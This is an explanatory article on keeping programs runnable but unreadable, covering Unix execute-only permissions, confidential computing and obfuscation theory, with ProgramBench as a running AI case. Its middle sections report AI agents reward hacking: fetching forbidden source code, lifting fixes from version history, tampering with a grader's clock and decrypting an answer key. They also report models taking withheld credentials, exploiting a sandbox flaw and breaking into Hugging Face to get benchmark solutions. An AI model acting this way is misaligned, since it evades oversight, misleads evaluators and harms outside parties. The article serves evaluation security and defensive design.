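# Letting a program be run but not read: obfuscation, trusted hardware and AI systems

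## What does it mean to run a program without being able to read it?

A computer program is a list of instructions, and people often use programs without seeing those instructions. Someone who looks up a train connection types in two stations and gets back a timetable, while the code that found the connection stays on the railway company's machines. Keeping a program usable but unreadable is an old aim in computer security. Software companies want to sell a product without giving away the method inside it. Programmers leave passwords and encryption keys in their code and hope that customers will not find them. AI developers want the same protection for models that cost a lot to train. This is harder when users run the program on their own computer, because that computer needs the instructions in some form to follow them.

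### Code, binaries and models

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python, with readable names and comments for colleagues. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor carries out, and discards the comments and most of the names. The binary is tedious to read, but it is complete, because it contains the instructions the processor needs to run the program. A decompiler turns a binary back into something like source code, usually with made-up names. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does, and how, without its source code. It can involve using a decompiler, watching the program while it runs, or testing it patiently. A person who can only give a program inputs and see its outputs has black-box access.

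AI models fit this vocabulary, except that a model's weights matter more than its code. The code that runs a language model is mostly arithmetic, and many different models use much the same arithmetic. The weights, which are the numbers (often many billions) that a model learned in training, determine how that particular model behaves, so anyone who copies them has, for practical purposes, copied the model. A model by itself only produces text. Developers connect it to tools such as a command line, through ordinary software called a scaffold, so that it can get work done. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

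AI auditors also have terms for access beyond the black box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to the model's weights and internal computations, including the ability to train it further, and grey-box access as a limited view of the inside. The paper adds "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model indirectly without being able to copy its weights.

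### A password checker in ten lines

The program below, in a notation close to Python, guards the code to a safe.

```
 1  # Ask Maria before changing the password.
 2  password = "k7vq2xw9rt4m"
 3  safe_code = "7731"
 4  guess = input("Password: ")
 5  if guess == password:
 6      print("Welcome. The safe opens with", safe_code)
 7  elif guess == "p3hz8ncd5yb1":
 8      print("Service mode. The safe opens with", safe_code)
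 9  else:
10      print("Wrong password.")
```

Line 1 is a comment, which the computer skips. Lines 2 and 3 store two pieces of text under a name. Line 4 waits for the user to type something. The remaining lines compare that text with the stored password, then with a second one, and print the matching reply.

A user with black-box access who types a wrong guess sees "Wrong password." and learns almost nothing. There are 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, strings of twelve lower-case letters and digits, so trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take 150 million years.

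Someone who reads the file can find the safe code in a few seconds. It is in line 3, so the reader doesn't need the password in line 2. Line 7 contains another password, which the owner of the safe may not know about. The reader can also see that the program accepts no third password and keeps no record of failed guesses. Someone who could only run the program could hardly establish this by testing, since any untested input might trigger some other behavior.

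Compiling the program would not help much. Maria and the variable names would disappear, but the passwords would have to stay because the program compares guesses with them. *Use of hard-coded password*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, gives a similar checker as an example of bad practice and calls extracting a password from a binary "exceedingly simple".

The cryptography blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014) describes a well-known repair. The programmer replaces the password in line 2 with its hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The program hashes each guess and compares the two hashes, so a reader of the file sees only a meaningless string in place of the password. This hides the password well if the password is hard to guess. It does not hide the safe code in line 3, which the program must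 be able to print. The reader can also test guesses on hardware of their choice, and at ten billion guesses a second the search would take 15 years instead of 150 million years. A password made up of ordinary words would be found far sooner.

### Who runs what, and who should not read it

Safes aside, three situations raise the problem for AI systems.

An AI agent may have to use a program that it should not inspect. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 compiled programs, among them the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agents got each program's documentation but not its source code, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. They were meant to study the original only from outside, as what the paper calls an "opaque oracle". The researchers therefore gave each binary an execute-only permission, which lets a user run a program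 but not read its contents, to keep agents from opening it with a reverse-engineering tool such as Ghidra. They also withheld the tests that scored the agents' work, so that agents could not write code just to pass them. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), forbid the agent to look up the original source code and warn that an automated judge will disqualify it if it does. Unlike the file permission, this rule depends on the agent following it or the judge catching violations.

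An AI developer may want to run a model on machines that belong to someone else. It may rent them from a data centre, or a customer such as a hospital may insist on having the model in its own building. Either way, the developer wants to keep the weights secret from the people who operate the machines. By default it has little protection. A cloud provider can ordinarily read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

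An AI system may also be able to read itself. A model cannot list its own weights by thinking, just as a person cannot list their own neurons. But an agent has tools, and it can open the weights file if those tools can reach the disk where the file is stored. The scaffold and the grader are easier to read because they are ordinary code and far shorter. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators of AI accidents by what they can access, whatever their official role. It counts system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), logs and the configuration of the surrounding software as grey-box access, and the weights as white-box access. By that classification, an agent that can open its own scaffold has grey-box access to itself.

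### Where the protection can sit

There are four places to put a barrier between the user and the program's workings.

- On another machine: the program runs elsewhere and only its results come back. (An execute-only permission is a weaker relative, with the operating system of the same machine as the only wall.)
- In the program's own form: obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand.
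- In the hardware: a trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that runs a program in memory the machine's owner cannot read, and the protected part is called an enclave.
- In encryption of the computation: fully homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it, so that only the holder of the key can read the result.

### What the adversary has

Whether a protection works depends on what the attacker can do. Hashing a password hides it from a casual reader of the file, but not from someone who can read the computer's memory when the correct password is entered. The table lists four attacker powers, from weakest to strongest, and who is likely to have each.

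| Power | Agent using a program it should not inspect | Developer's model on someone else's machine | AI system that might read itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Always, since the agent has to use the program | Every customer | Always |
| The file | Yes, unless a permission or a separate machine prevents it | The operator, unless the file is encrypted on disk | Yes, if its tools reach the place where the file lies |
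| The running memory | With administrator rights, or through a gap in the permissions | The operator's administrators | With administrator rights on the machine that runs it |
| The physical machine | Only with a person's help | Data centre staff, or a customer with the machine in its own building | Only with a person's help |

Memory has its own row because encrypting a file on disk protects it only while nobody is using it. An ordinary processor can run only unencrypted instructions, so the program has to decrypt itself first, and an administrator who copies the memory at that moment gets the whole program.

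The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes enclaves, distinguishes two kinds of physical attack in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Basic attacks include plugging a device into a port or listening to the traffic between chips, while invasive attacks involve electron microscopes. The group expects enclaves to deal with only the basic kind. ANSSI, however, states that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise. The agency also lists two other adversaries: another customer whose programs share the same machine, and the manufacturer of the processor, who may be able to copy the keys built into it.

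Even the weakest power on the list can reveal more than it seems to. Suppose the password checker compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first difference. A guess with the right first character then takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who can measure the delay precisely enough can find the first character in at most 36 guesses, then the second, and so on, until they have the whole password after at most 432. Leaks through timing, memory access or power use are called side channels. They get around otherwise sound protections, so the Confidential Computing Consortium treats the absence of exploitable side channels as a key assumption behind the secrecy that enclaves offer.

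### What no method can hide

Even with a perfect barrier and no side channels, someone who can run a program freely can learn whatever can be inferred from its outputs, and no method can prevent this. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives two examples. If a program prints its author's credit card number whenever the input is 0, every correct version of the program will reveal the number. If the number appears only in a comment that doesn't affect what the program does, a good obfuscator should be able to hide it.

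How much this limit matters depends on the program. A program might compute a delivery fee as a fixed charge plus a rate per kilogram. A user who suspects this formula can work out both numbers from the fees for two parcels of different weights, and then has an equivalent program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) explain in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that having a program is fundamentally different from having black-box access to it, unless a user can learn the function exactly by querying it. Their standard example of a function that nobody can learn this way, which is similar to the password checker, returns one secret string when the input equals another secret string, and a row of zeros otherwise. Most useful programs are harder to learn than the delivery fee but easier than this function, and so are AI models, since every answer reveals something about the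 model.

"Freely" here means that the program's owner cannot limit how it is used. A company that keeps its program on its own machine can count queries, refuse suspicious ones and cut a customer off, but it can do none of this once the customer holds a copy, even an unreadable one. *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* gives the example of a program that contains a signing key and issues digital certificates. A user with an obfuscated copy may never find the key but can go on signing certificates forever, whereas a user who reached the program inside a sealed box can sign nothing more once the box is gone.

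### Secrecy, integrity and confinement

Secrecy is easy to confuse with two other properties people want from a protected program, integrity and confinement. For the password checker, secrecy means that nobody reads lines 2, 3 and 7. Integrity means that nobody alters the program, for instance by changing line 5 so that it accepts every guess. An attacker who can do that does not need the password. Confinement means that the program cannot act outside its bounds, for instance by sending a copy of every guess to its author.

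A technology can keep data secret without hiding the code or proving that the right program ran. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a trusted execution environment by three properties: outsiders cannot view its data, alter its data or alter its code. Some products also keep the code secret, but the definition does not require it. ANSSI writes that enclaves do not ensure secrecy of code, because the processor needs an unencrypted program to start from. A developer who wants to hide a model in an enclave therefore has to start with a small public program that then fetches the secret part from encrypted storage. Homomorphic encryption keeps the data secret, but by itself it does not assure the data's owner that the machine ran the right program on it.

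Confinement was the first of the three to be named as a problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from leaking a customer's data to the program's owner. He noted that the owner may have secrets too, since the program may be proprietary, but set that aside as a separate problem. The bill is one of the channels he listed for a leak, because a program can encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount it charges. He also pointed out that a leak is worse for the customer than a malfunction, because wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, while a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

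The three AI situations require different combinations of secrecy, integrity and confinement. The agent in a benchmark must not read its grader, which requires secrecy, or edit it, which requires integrity. The developer whose model runs in a rented data centre cares most about secrecy, while the customer who types medical records into that model cares about confinement. For an AI system that can reach its own weights, secrecy would stop it from reading them, integrity would stop it from changing them, and confinement would stop it from sending a copy to another machine. Confinement is needed even with secrecy, because an agent can copy a file without understanding its contents.

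## Can an AI agent be kept from reading a program it is allowed to run?

The easiest way to keep an agent from reading a program it can run is to make the file execute-only, which an administrator can do with one short command. Linux and other Unix systems have offered this permission for decades. It stops an agent from opening the program in a decompiler, provided that the agent uses a suitably restricted account. It is much less reliable if the agent tampers with the conditions under which the program runs, and it does not protect copies of the source code stored elsewhere.

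### The execute bit

Every file on a Unix system has an owner and belongs to a group of users. The system keeps three switches, called bits, each for the owner, the group and everybody else. The read bit lets a user see the file's contents, the write bit lets them change it, and the execute bit lets them run it as a program. Administrators write the nine bits as three digits, each the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. A typical program has mode 755, so its owner may do everything (4 + 2 + 1) and everyone else may read and run it (4 + 1). Mode 111 sets only the execute bits.

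A user can run a file they cannot read because the kernel, the core of the operating system, loads the program for them. The kernel may read any file, so it can copy the instructions from the disk into memory and start the processor on them. If the same user tries to copy the file or open it in Ghidra, the kernel checks the read bit and denies access.

Linux extends some of this protection to the running program. Users can normally look up details of the programs they have started in special files that the kernel provides. They cannot do this for a program whose file has mode 111, according to Red Hat's *proc perms don't change with file*, a support note for two older versions of the company's Linux. Changing the file's mode does not change the permissions of a program that is already running.

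Mode 111 removes even the owner's read permission, but the owner can restore it, because Unix lets owners change the mode of their own files. The administrator account, called root, can read the file whatever its mode. An agent must therefore work under an account that neither owns the program nor has administrator rights. This is easy to get wrong, because agents often work inside a container, an isolated environment that shares the machine's kernel. Docker, a popular container program, runs everything in the container as root by default.

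Mode 111 also fails for scripts, which are programs run from their source code, such as the password checker that guards Maria's safe. When a user runs the checker, the kernel starts the Python interpreter to execute the script. The interpreter has to read the script, but it has the same rights as the user, so without the read bit it stops with an error. Maria could use mode 111 only after compiling the checker into a binary.

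| Who tries | Binary with mode 111 | Script with mode 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Can run it but not read it | Can neither run nor read it |
| Owner | Can run it, and can restore the read permission | Can restore the read permission, then run it |
| Root | Can run and read it | Can run and read it |

An administrator can also keep a script secret by letting the agent run only that script under a second account. The interpreter can then read the file because it runs with the second account's permissions, but the agent itself can only start the script.

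### Rebuilding 200 programs from the outside

ProgramBench is the largest test so far of what agents can do with programs they may run but not read. Yang and colleagues built it from open-source projects, most of them written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median project has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. For each project, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled the program and wrote tests that record how it responds to various inputs. The 248,853 tests check only what a user could observe, such as printed text or changed files, so a copy written in any programming language can pass.

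Mode 111 alone did not hide the source code. At first the team compiled each program in the container the agent would later use, then ran scripts to delete the source code. The scripts kept missing hidden files and leftovers from the compiler, and agents found them. The team now copies the finished binary into a fresh container, deletes the project's version history and cuts off internet access. Before scoring, it deletes every file identical to the original program, because a few agents had handed in the original with a thin wrapper around it.

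The team published results for nine models in May 2026. Each model had up to six hours and 1,000 steps per program, and none reproduced any program completely. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not pass 95% of the tests on any program.

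Models improved quickly after that. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's authors, announced on May 12 that GPT-5.5 had completely solved a first program, in C at one setting and in Python at another. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported scores of 87.6% for that model, 86.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5.

The jump from 3% to 87.6% looks larger than it is, because the two numbers measure different things. The May figure is the share of programs on which a model passed nearly all the tests, and the September figure is the average share of tests passed. A model that passed 94% of the tests on every program would score zero by the first measure and 94% by the second. Anthropic also dropped the six-hour limit and left out 34 of the 200 programs because the original programs passed less than 90% of their tests. Even so, a model that reproduces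 seven-eighths of the tested behavior has learned a great deal about a program without seeing its code.

Some of that knowledge may come from training, since the programs are public and a model may have seen their source code. File permissions cannot remove what a model has already learned. To check whether models were reciting from memory, Yang and colleagues repeated the test but required the copy to be in a different language from the original. Scores fell for the two Opus models, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. The drop for the Opus models is consistent with reciting. But the rule also pushed models toward Python, which may suit some of them better than the language they would have chosen, so the experiment does not establish whether they were reciting.

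Other behavior is hard to discover by running the program. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, compares it to a backdoor that opens only for one string, like the second password in line 7 of Maria's checker. Its real example is seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data. The benchmark tests two seqtk commands, hrum and kfreq, that according to the critique do not appear in the documentation the agents receive. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 programs and reported no test that used an undocumented command. If the critique is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case, and part of the gap to a perfect score comes from behavior that even a highly skilled agent could only guess.

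### Forbidding instead of preventing

Before the ProgramBench team cut off internet access, it allowed access but forbade the agents to use it to find the source code. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes downloaded the source code from GitHub anyway when it could work out which project a program came from, usually from the program's own help text. The team made the rules more specific, but more capable models found ways around the wording, for instance by installing the program as a component of another project and reading the copy that the installer left on disk.

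Yang and colleagues then measured how often this happened. They gave four models internet access along with the prohibition. Nine AI judges, three copies each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed the record of every attempt, and an attempt counted as cheating if at least five judges flagged it. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. Most violations consisted of looking up source code.

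The judges disagreed on 40–57% of the programs for the three models that cheated often. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had read the source code of public libraries that the program used, which was also on the machine. Five judges called this cheating, while the other four pointed out that the libraries were not the program itself. In another case, the model had read a project's public documentation on the web, and five of the nine judges decided this was not cheating. Agreement among the judges was 0.57 on a standard scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

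AI judges do better when the offense is clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in which an agent could edit the test files or write the expected answers straight into its program, and found an AI judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Reading a program's source code is often ambiguous, since programmers routinely and legitimately read other people's code, and a judge has to decide which code was too close to the original. ProgramBench concludes that internet access should be blocked entirely.

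*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that the ProgramBench team later wrote that agents were reward hacking even with the internet blocked while they worked. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the test's makers did not intend.

### Sharing a machine with the program

Yang and colleagues state that their precautions together "ensure that decompilation is impossible". The precautions do prevent the agent from opening the file in a tool such as Ghidra, but the general claim is too strong because the agent and the program still run in the same container.

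Whoever starts a program controls much of its environment, including its working folder, its configuration files, and often the helper programs and shared libraries it uses. For example, if a program passes a list to the system's sorting tool, an agent that has replaced that tool with its own can see exactly what the program passes, which reveals how the program divides up its work. A substituted library reveals more, because its code runs inside the program and can read the program's unencrypted instructions in memory.

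The agent may also be able to watch the program from outside while it runs, seeing which files it creates, how long each step takes and how much memory it uses. Linux withholds the more revealing details of an execute-only program, but an exploitable kernel flaw or special rights granted by the administrator could expose them.

ProgramBench's recommended configuration blocks some of these routes by denying the agent network access, root privileges and permission to trace other programs. But the agent still controls the environment the program runs in. After the benchmark's release, a developer testing a model on it saw the model use that control, for example by giving the program fake versions of the tools it calls. The developer asked the ProgramBench team either to forbid such methods explicitly or to offer a version that runs the program in a separate container.

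The benchmark's rules arguably cover this already. They require agents to learn about the program only through its normal user interface, and they forbid disassemblers and tracing tools by name. But an agent that breaks these rules can still learn about the program's design, so some of the protection that the paper attributes to the barrier depends on agents obeying the rules. How much this affects scores is unclear. An agent that sees which tools a program calls has a hint about its design but still has to write the program.

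### Running the program somewhere else

A stronger design puts the program on a separate machine, and the agent sends requests containing the options it wants, the input text and any input files. A small gateway checks the form and size of each request, starts a fresh copy of the program in an empty folder with fixed settings, and sends back the output and any files the program produced. Then it deletes everything. The agent never has the program file, shares no memory with the program and cannot choose which libraries it loads. The design also works for scripts, since the interpreter runs on the separate machine too.

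A separate container on the same machine gives much the same separation at lower cost, but both containers rely on one kernel. Anthropic reports that during external testing in 2026, a partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in the sandbox meant to confine it and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, but it shows that software isolation on a shared machine can have flaws that a current model is able to find.

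The program behind the gateway can itself leak secrets, because many useful programs read files on request. The PHP interpreter, one of the 200 programs in ProgramBench, runs whatever PHP code it receives, and a few lines of PHP can open any file that the interpreter's account may read. If that includes the interpreter's own binary, an agent can get a copy of it. An execute-only permission on the binary is therefore still useful as a second safeguard inside the separate machine.

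The interface must also allow no more than it appears to. Anthropic found in internal testing that a model with a tool for fetching web pages could use it to run its own code outside the sandbox and send requests of its choosing. The tool accepted any address the model made up, so Anthropic limited it to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results.

Running the program on a separate machine makes it less convenient to use. In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues found that four representative models spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running or examining the original program, and each of those actions would become a request to another machine. Programs with menus and keyboard shortcuts need a session that stays open between requests, and a video converter needs large files sent back and forth. A team building a benchmark could engineer around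 these problems, but an operator whose agent does ordinary office work may decide that a particular program is not worth the trouble. The agent can also still learn about the program from its outputs, as it can with any other barrier.

### Keys an agent can use but not see

The same arrangement suits passwords and encryption keys. An agent that sends email, uploads code or queries a paid database must prove it is authorized, and the simplest way is to put the password in a file or setting where the agent's tools can find it. But the agent can leak anything it can read, either by mistake or because malicious text on a web page tricked it.

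Hiding the key elsewhere on the agent's machine is a weak remedy. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, reports that earlier versions of the model searched running programs for credentials a number of times. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including those for messaging services, source code storage and Anthropic's API.

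A separate service can use a key on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never holds it. Suppose an agent publishes a company's software updates, and customers' computers install an update only if it carries the company's digital signature. The signing key stays on another machine. The agent sends the finished update to that machine, which checks that the update has passed its tests and returns a signature. A gateway can protect passwords in a similar way, by adding them to the agent's requests after the requests leave the agent's machine. SSH, the standard software for logging in to remote computers, has long included a helper that holds the private key and uses it to answer login challenges, so programs that use the helper never receive the key.

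This protects the key but does not necessarily prevent its misuse. An agent that cannot see the signing key can still ask for a signature on a harmful update, and will get one if the checks let it through. The checks therefore matter as much as the separation. A payment service might accept only known recipients and amounts below a limit, and ask a person about the rest. If an agent misuses such a service, the operator can block the agent without replacing the key. Maria could go further and connect her checker to the safe's lock, so that it opens the safe without printing the code and the output contains no secret.

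### When the answers lie within reach

Most of the evidence about what agents do when something they should not read is within reach comes from tests of AI systems. A test needs a grader and often a set of correct answers, and reading either would help an agent that is trying to score well. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that this problem is harder to manage with agents than with earlier models, because agents often have flexible tools such as code execution and internet access.

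The most common leak is a project's version history. Several coding benchmarks ask an agent to fix a bug that programmers have already fixed. The history records every change to the code, so if the benchmark's makers leave in the later changes, the agent can find the fix in its own folder. Yang and colleagues report that on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind, some models moved the project forward to the fixed version and submitted the difference as their own work. The benchmark's maintainers corrected the problem in October 2025.

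The problem reappeared in a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how a model in training at their company, Poolside, gained 20% on it over a weekend and reached about 64%, enough to lead the public ranking ahead of much larger models. The model did not improve on other tests, and the team found that the task files still contained the full history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an agent to audit attempts on the benchmark and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the repair in 63% of its successful solutions instead of working it out. When Jain's team sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's scores dropped sharply.

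Newer models more often recognize that they are being tested, and this tends to go together with looking for existing answers. On 50 tasks from Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, Ehrenberg found signs of such awareness in 49% of attempts by Claude Fable 5, against 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. In one attempt, Fable 5 wrote that the task seemed to match a change in a public project and proposed checking for internet access to see how the project had done it. In July 2026, the benchmark's makers responded by restricting agents' internet access to approved sites. They also now rank models only on the 88 of 100 tasks where no agent had managed to cheat.

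An agent can also cheat by altering its grader. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, its tests of AI research engineering. In one case, a model replaced the function that measures time, so the scoring program recorded a false speed. Hiding the grader's source code would not have been enough to prevent this, because the grader also needed a clock that the agent could not alter. Running the grader on another machine would have provided one.

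Encryption did not protect the answers in BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take long web searches to answer. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the model worked out during the test which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The effect on the score was small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 counts 11 answers that the model reached in unintended ways, and corrects the score of its multi-agent version from 86.81% to 86.57%. This weakness is hard to avoid in a public benchmark, because anyone who runs the test must decrypt the answers to grade with them, so the means of decryption must be public too. Such encryption keeps answers out of search results and training data, but it can't keep them from an agent that can find the instructions and run code.

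In the most serious case so far, the answers were on another company's machines. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one model it had not released on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems in which a model has to demonstrate working attacks on known software flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that the models ran without the guardrails that might normally limit attacks. They left their test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI writes that they then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to the benchmark, and broke into its systems to get information they could use to cheat.

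The intrusion began on July 11 and Hugging Face ended it on July 13, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders on July 21. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer material the models reached was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym, stored in five datasets. Axios also reported a second incident, in which an OpenAI agent reached material connected with CyberGym that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. A model that has the solutions can submit them, so a good score on those problems would no longer show that it can write an attack.

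The solutions were well protected by the standards of the earlier cases, since they were not on the agents' machine and the agents had no permission to read them. The models reached them because they were unusually good at breaking into computers, the skill the test measured, and because nothing stopped them from leaving their own environment. A separate machine is a much better barrier than a file permission, but it is only as secure as the software that controls access to it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it plans tighter network controls, stricter confinement of running code, and closer monitoring of models' actions and written reasoning. It also says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe.

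## Can mathematics make a program unreadable?

File permissions and separate machines protect a program only until an attacker gets the file. Obfuscation assumes the attacker already has it. Programmers have scrambled code for decades, by hand or with commercial tools, but without proof that a patient reader can't understand the result. Cryptographers, who want such a proof, showed in 2001 that no method can hide everything about every program. In 2020 they showed that a weaker kind of hiding is possible for every program, but the methods with a solid proof are far too slow to use.

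### The virtual black box

The idea of using mathematics to make a program unreadable is as old as public-key cryptography. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) traces it to a 1976 paper by Diffie and Hellman. In modern terms, Diffie and Hellman proposed obfuscating an encryption program that contained a secret key, then publishing the result. Everyone could then encrypt messages, but only the person who knew the key could decrypt them.

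Barak and colleagues first published a precise definition of the goal in 2001. An obfuscator O takes a program P and returns a program O(P) that gives the same outputs and is not unreasonably larger or slower. It is a virtual black-box obfuscator if nobody can learn more from O(P) than from black-box access to P. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S for which this difference is negligible:

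|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]|

A is given the obfuscated program and answers a yes-or-no question about P, outputting 1 for yes. S answers the same question given only the size of P and P's outputs on inputs S chooses. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n, the length in bits of the program's secrets, grows.

Someone with black-box access to Maria's password checker, for example, can do little better than guess whether the password starts with "k". Under this definition, having the obfuscated file would not improve their guess.

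### Why no method works for every program

The impossibility proof uses two small programs that share two secret strings, a and b, each k random bits long.

- C returns b if its input is a. On any other input it returns k zeros.
- D takes a program as its input and runs it on a. It returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone obfuscates both programs and gives away O(C) and O(D). The recipient cannot read either one, but can run O(D) with the file O(C) as its input. O(C) behaves exactly like C, so it turns a into b, and O(D) returns 1. If O(C) were replaced with an obfuscated program that always returns zeros, O(D) would return 0. The recipient can therefore find out which of the two they hold with a single run.

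Someone with black-box access has no file to give to D. They can try inputs on C, but each guess equals a with probability 2⁻ᵏ. They can also submit their own programs to D, but a program written without knowing the secrets turns a into b with the same probability. For k = 128, they need about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts, which would take about 10²¹ years at ten billion a second. Until an attempt succeeds, they can't distinguish C from a program that always returns zeros.

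The argument doesn't depend on how O works, so it applies to every obfuscator. It also works with a single program, because C and D can share one file with a switch that selects between them. Cryptographers usually model programs as circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. This complicates the argument because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, too few to take in its own description. Barak and colleagues got around this by letting the attacker feed in the other circuit gate by gate, using encrypted values.

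According to Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026), the underlying reason is that someone who has a program's code can run the program on that code, while someone who has only the program's answers cannot.

C and D are artificial programs with no commercial use. The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but leaves open whether some method works for a particular useful one. Barak and colleagues also built encryption schemes, signature schemes and pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random) that are secure in normal use, but anyone who holds a program that computes them can recover the key. Diffie and Hellman's recipe therefore cannot be safe for every encryption program. The proof also assumes that the attacker holds the whole program, and Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) used secure hardware to get around it.

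### Password checks and other locks

Maria's checker is one of the programs that obfuscation can protect. Hashing hid her password but left the safe code readable in line 3. She can fix that by encrypting the safe code with a key that the program derives from the password. The program can then decrypt the safe code only when someone enters the correct password, so a person reading the file has to guess the password to get the safe code.

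The service password in line 7 would get its own hash and encrypted text. A reader would still not know that password, but would see that there are two passwords, which a black-box user would not learn. Maria could hide the number of passwords by adding a few dummy entries that match no password.

In 2017 two groups of cryptographers extended the trick to a larger class of programs, using a method called lockable obfuscation. Each program computes a function f of its input, compares the result with a secret lock value, and releases a message if they match. For example, f might remove spaces from a long passphrase and correct common typing errors before the comparison. The method hides f, the lock value and the message, as long as the lock value is unpredictable even to someone who knows f.

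Its security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method for large systems with errors.

Lockable obfuscation does not contradict the impossibility proof. D has the right form for it, with f running the submitted program on a and b as the lock value, and it can hide D when the attacker has only D. An attacker who also has C can run C on a to get b, so b is no longer unpredictable and the protection fails.

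### Indistinguishability obfuscation

In the same 2001 paper, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An efficient obfuscator O achieves it if two conditions hold:

- O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
- For any two circuits P₀ and P₁ of equal size that agree on every input, and for every efficient attacker A, the difference |Pr[A(O(P₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(P₁)) = 1]| is negligible.

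Suppose one program computes 2 × (x + 3) and another computes 2 × x + 6. After obfuscation, nobody can tell which one the author started from. The impossibility proof does not apply here because C and the program that returns only zeros give different outputs on the input a, and iO's guarantee covers only programs that give the same output on every input.

An obfuscator of this kind exists if it can take unlimited time, but making a fast one is hard. The slow version goes through all circuits in alphabetical order and returns the first one that behaves like P. Two equivalent programs therefore produce the same file, so the output doesn't reveal which one was obfuscated.

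iO can look like a weak promise, since it never says that any particular secret stays hidden. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that it is nevertheless the best possible obfuscation. Suppose some other method, B, hides the secrets of P as well as any method can. Add filler to P until it is as long as B(P). The two now have the same size and behavior, so nobody can tell iO(P) from iO(B(P)). But anyone who has B(P) can compute iO(B(P)) on their own, so iO(B(P)) reveals nothing that B(P) did not already reveal. The same must then be true of iO(P).

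So Maria would not need to know the trick with the encrypted safe code. She could add filler to her original ten lines and run them through an iO obfuscator. The result would hide both secrets as well as the hand-made version does, provided her original program and the hand-made version behave identically on every input.

However, iO cannot hide a secret if no other method can, and its definition does not identify which secrets those are, so each use needs its own proof. iO also cannot limit how often someone uses their copy. If Maria's checker locked itself after three wrong guesses, an attacker could restore the file and make three more.

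Quantum hardware could lift part of this last limit. Shmueli and Zhandry prove that iO, together with LWE and another standard assumption, would allow a signing key that works only once. The key is a quantum state that its owner cannot copy, and signing destroys it.

### A branch that nobody can find

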